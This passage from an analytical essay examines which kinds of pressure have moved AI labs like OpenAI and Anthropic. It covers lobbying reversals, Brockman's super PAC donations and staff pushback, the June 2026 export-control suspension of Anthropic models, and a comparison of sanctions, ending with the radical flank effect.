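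By 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards doing so. It dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It also proposed SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible models for federal law, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that by September OpenAI was backing two bipartisan federal bills that would require independent audits of AI labs.

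### Election money and OpenAI's staff

The industry also spent money to influence which legislators were elected. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million and gave half of it. By mid-2026 their $25 million made up about a third of the money the network had raised, according to The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies.

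Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of the network's main targets. It spent millions opposing him, and he lost his congressional primary in June 2026. By then the network had endorsed his law. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

OpenAI employees objected to the company's links with Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the relationship, Transformer reports. On 1 June, Jason Kwon previewed a blog post on the subject for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that no outside political group spoke for the company and that Brockman had acted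 in a personal capacity.

The statement was not a full break. Lehane had advised on setting up the network. The director of an affiliated group, Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied that it or its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

According to Yildirim, Brockman went further that month and told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how the group kept "reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more. The decision became public at the end of September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) puts the amount he withheld at $25 million.

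Staff probably deserve much of the credit. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that competition for the best AI researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that pays so much to keep people has reason to listen to them. In July, some OpenAI employees gave more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. Outside pressure may have helped, since QuitGPT had made the donations of OpenAI's leaders an issue months earlier. But the best-known appeal from Democratic campaign workers, who urged their party to refuse the network's money, did not come until September.

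Brockman's decision cost OpenAI nothing directly, because the money was his. Changing its position on the Illinois bill could cost the company more, because it gave up a chance of protection from lawsuits, but that protection would also have covered its rivals. Neither move weakened OpenAI against its competitors. By the time the public learned that Brockman was holding back the rest of the money, the first $25 million had been given and Bores had lost.

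OpenAI's staff had less influence on the company's wider politics. Yildirim notes that the company was among the backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians on data centre standards and try to prevent moratoriums.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a lab to take its best public model off the market, which no campaigner had done. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic suspended it and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, ending a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that the White House also sought limits on OpenAI's models, and that its abrupt change of policy drew swift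 opposition.

The suspension was compulsory because the export controls made it unlawful for Anthropic to carry on. In February, the company had refused the same administration's demands, since the Pentagon's threats still left it free to accept the consequences and go to court. A legal prohibition can succeed where a severe penalty fails, particularly if the company thinks the demand is wrong.

The suspension also shows that a leading lab can survive nearly three weeks without selling its best model, since Anthropic still held its record share offering in November. But the restrictions didn't stop Anthropic from training new models, so they are poor evidence of how a pause in development would affect a lab.

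### Comparing the sanctions

The table compares groups by what they could do to a lab that refused them.

| Who applied pressure | Available sanction | Most significant result | What labs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general reviewing OpenAI's restructuring | Blocking or delaying the deal | Nonprofit control, with safety terms a court can enforce | Not pressed on profit caps; nonprofit authority over AGI not restored |
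| People suing in court | Damages and court orders | Parental controls in ChatGPT | An independent monitor |
| Staff | Leaving, or criticising the company | End of OpenAI's exit terms; Google's withdrawal from Project Maven | Support for SB 1047; freedom to publish confidential warnings |
| Customers | Cancelling subscriptions | Return of GPT-4o; amended Pentagon terms | An end to OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
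| Voters | Local bans; electing stricter legislators | OpenAI's pledges on energy costs and secrecy | Support for data-centre moratoriums |
| Protesters and petitioners | Publicity | No clear direct concession | A six-month pause; a ban on superintelligence |

Officials who could block a transaction obtained the most detailed and enforceable terms, but they have this leverage only when a lab is asking for their permission.

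Lawsuits have had less certain results. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued, but it was also under pressure from other sources. Musk lost his case.

Staff have won the widest range of concessions, from a revised contract clause to withdrawal from a military project. They tend to succeed when many of them care about an issue and the company can satisfy them with a specific change. They have not persuaded a lab to give up a major source of revenue since Project Maven.

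An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the groups asked for different things. Customers mostly wanted changes to a product or a contract, while protesters wanted labs to stop their main activity. If customers had demanded a six-month pause, they might have failed too.

### Cost or weakness

Cases that met only one of the two conditions are more informative. OpenAI refused to promise a pause in 2023, and Hassabis stayed silent during Trazzi's hunger strike. Both demands would have been easy to grant, but the people making them could impose no real sanction, and the labs granted neither. PauseAI's protest over Gemini's late safety report also sought something easy to grant, though Google published a fuller report at about the same time. These cases suggest that making an easy demand isn't enough when a lab can safely ignore the person asking.

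Governments won promises from labs at the White House and in Seoul even though they had little to threaten them with, and some of those promises looked demanding as written. A government can offer companies a place in policy discussions and influence over later rules, which a protester can't. Labs may respond to such offers as well as to threats.

No case on record shows outside pressure, short of a legal order, making a lab accept a heavy and lasting disadvantage against its rivals, even when the threatened sanction was strong. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but did not get what it demanded. When voters could block building sites, OpenAI offered to pay for power lines but not to stop building. The attorneys general won more, but the control they preserved didn't stop OpenAI from raising money.

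Neither explanation accounts for everything. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview without any known demand, apparently because its leaders wanted to. Their wishes are also the simplest explanation of the company's refusal in February, so campaigners have reason to care about who runs a lab as well as how to threaten it.

### Whether protest helped indirectly

Protesters who win no concessions directly may still make it easier for others to win them. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect. When some people demand a ban, a lab's managers may be more willing to accept outside testing, and officials may find it easier to ask for that testing.

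The 2023 pause letter is the best candidate for a refused demand that made milder ones easier to accept. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, admitted that "a pause never materialized". But its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had happened since, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Altman's behaviour also fits the theory, since he criticised the call for a pause and then signed a warning about extinction that required nothing of him.

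The evidence is weak, however. The organisers had a strong incentive to take credit, and ChatGPT had alarmed the public and politicians before the letter. The European Union had been working on its AI law since 2021. Nobody can know what the White House would have obtained in July 2023 without the letter, and no company has said that it signed the voluntary commitments in order to avoid a pause.

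Something similar happened in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal and the labs' leaders instead endorsed a slower pace. The Hugging Face attack and the approaching midterms explain that endorsement at least as well as Sanders's demand does. More than 1,000 lab employees had also called for pacing that July, and the labs had much more reason to listen to them than to outsiders.

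Protest can also work against moderates. David Sacks distrusted even Amodei's conditional proposal, and an official who shares that distrust may use calls for a total ban to discredit people who want only audits. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as minutes or messages in which managers discussed granting a smaller demand to avoid a larger one. The closest record so far is the Slack messages about Leading the Future, which show managers worrying about their own employees.
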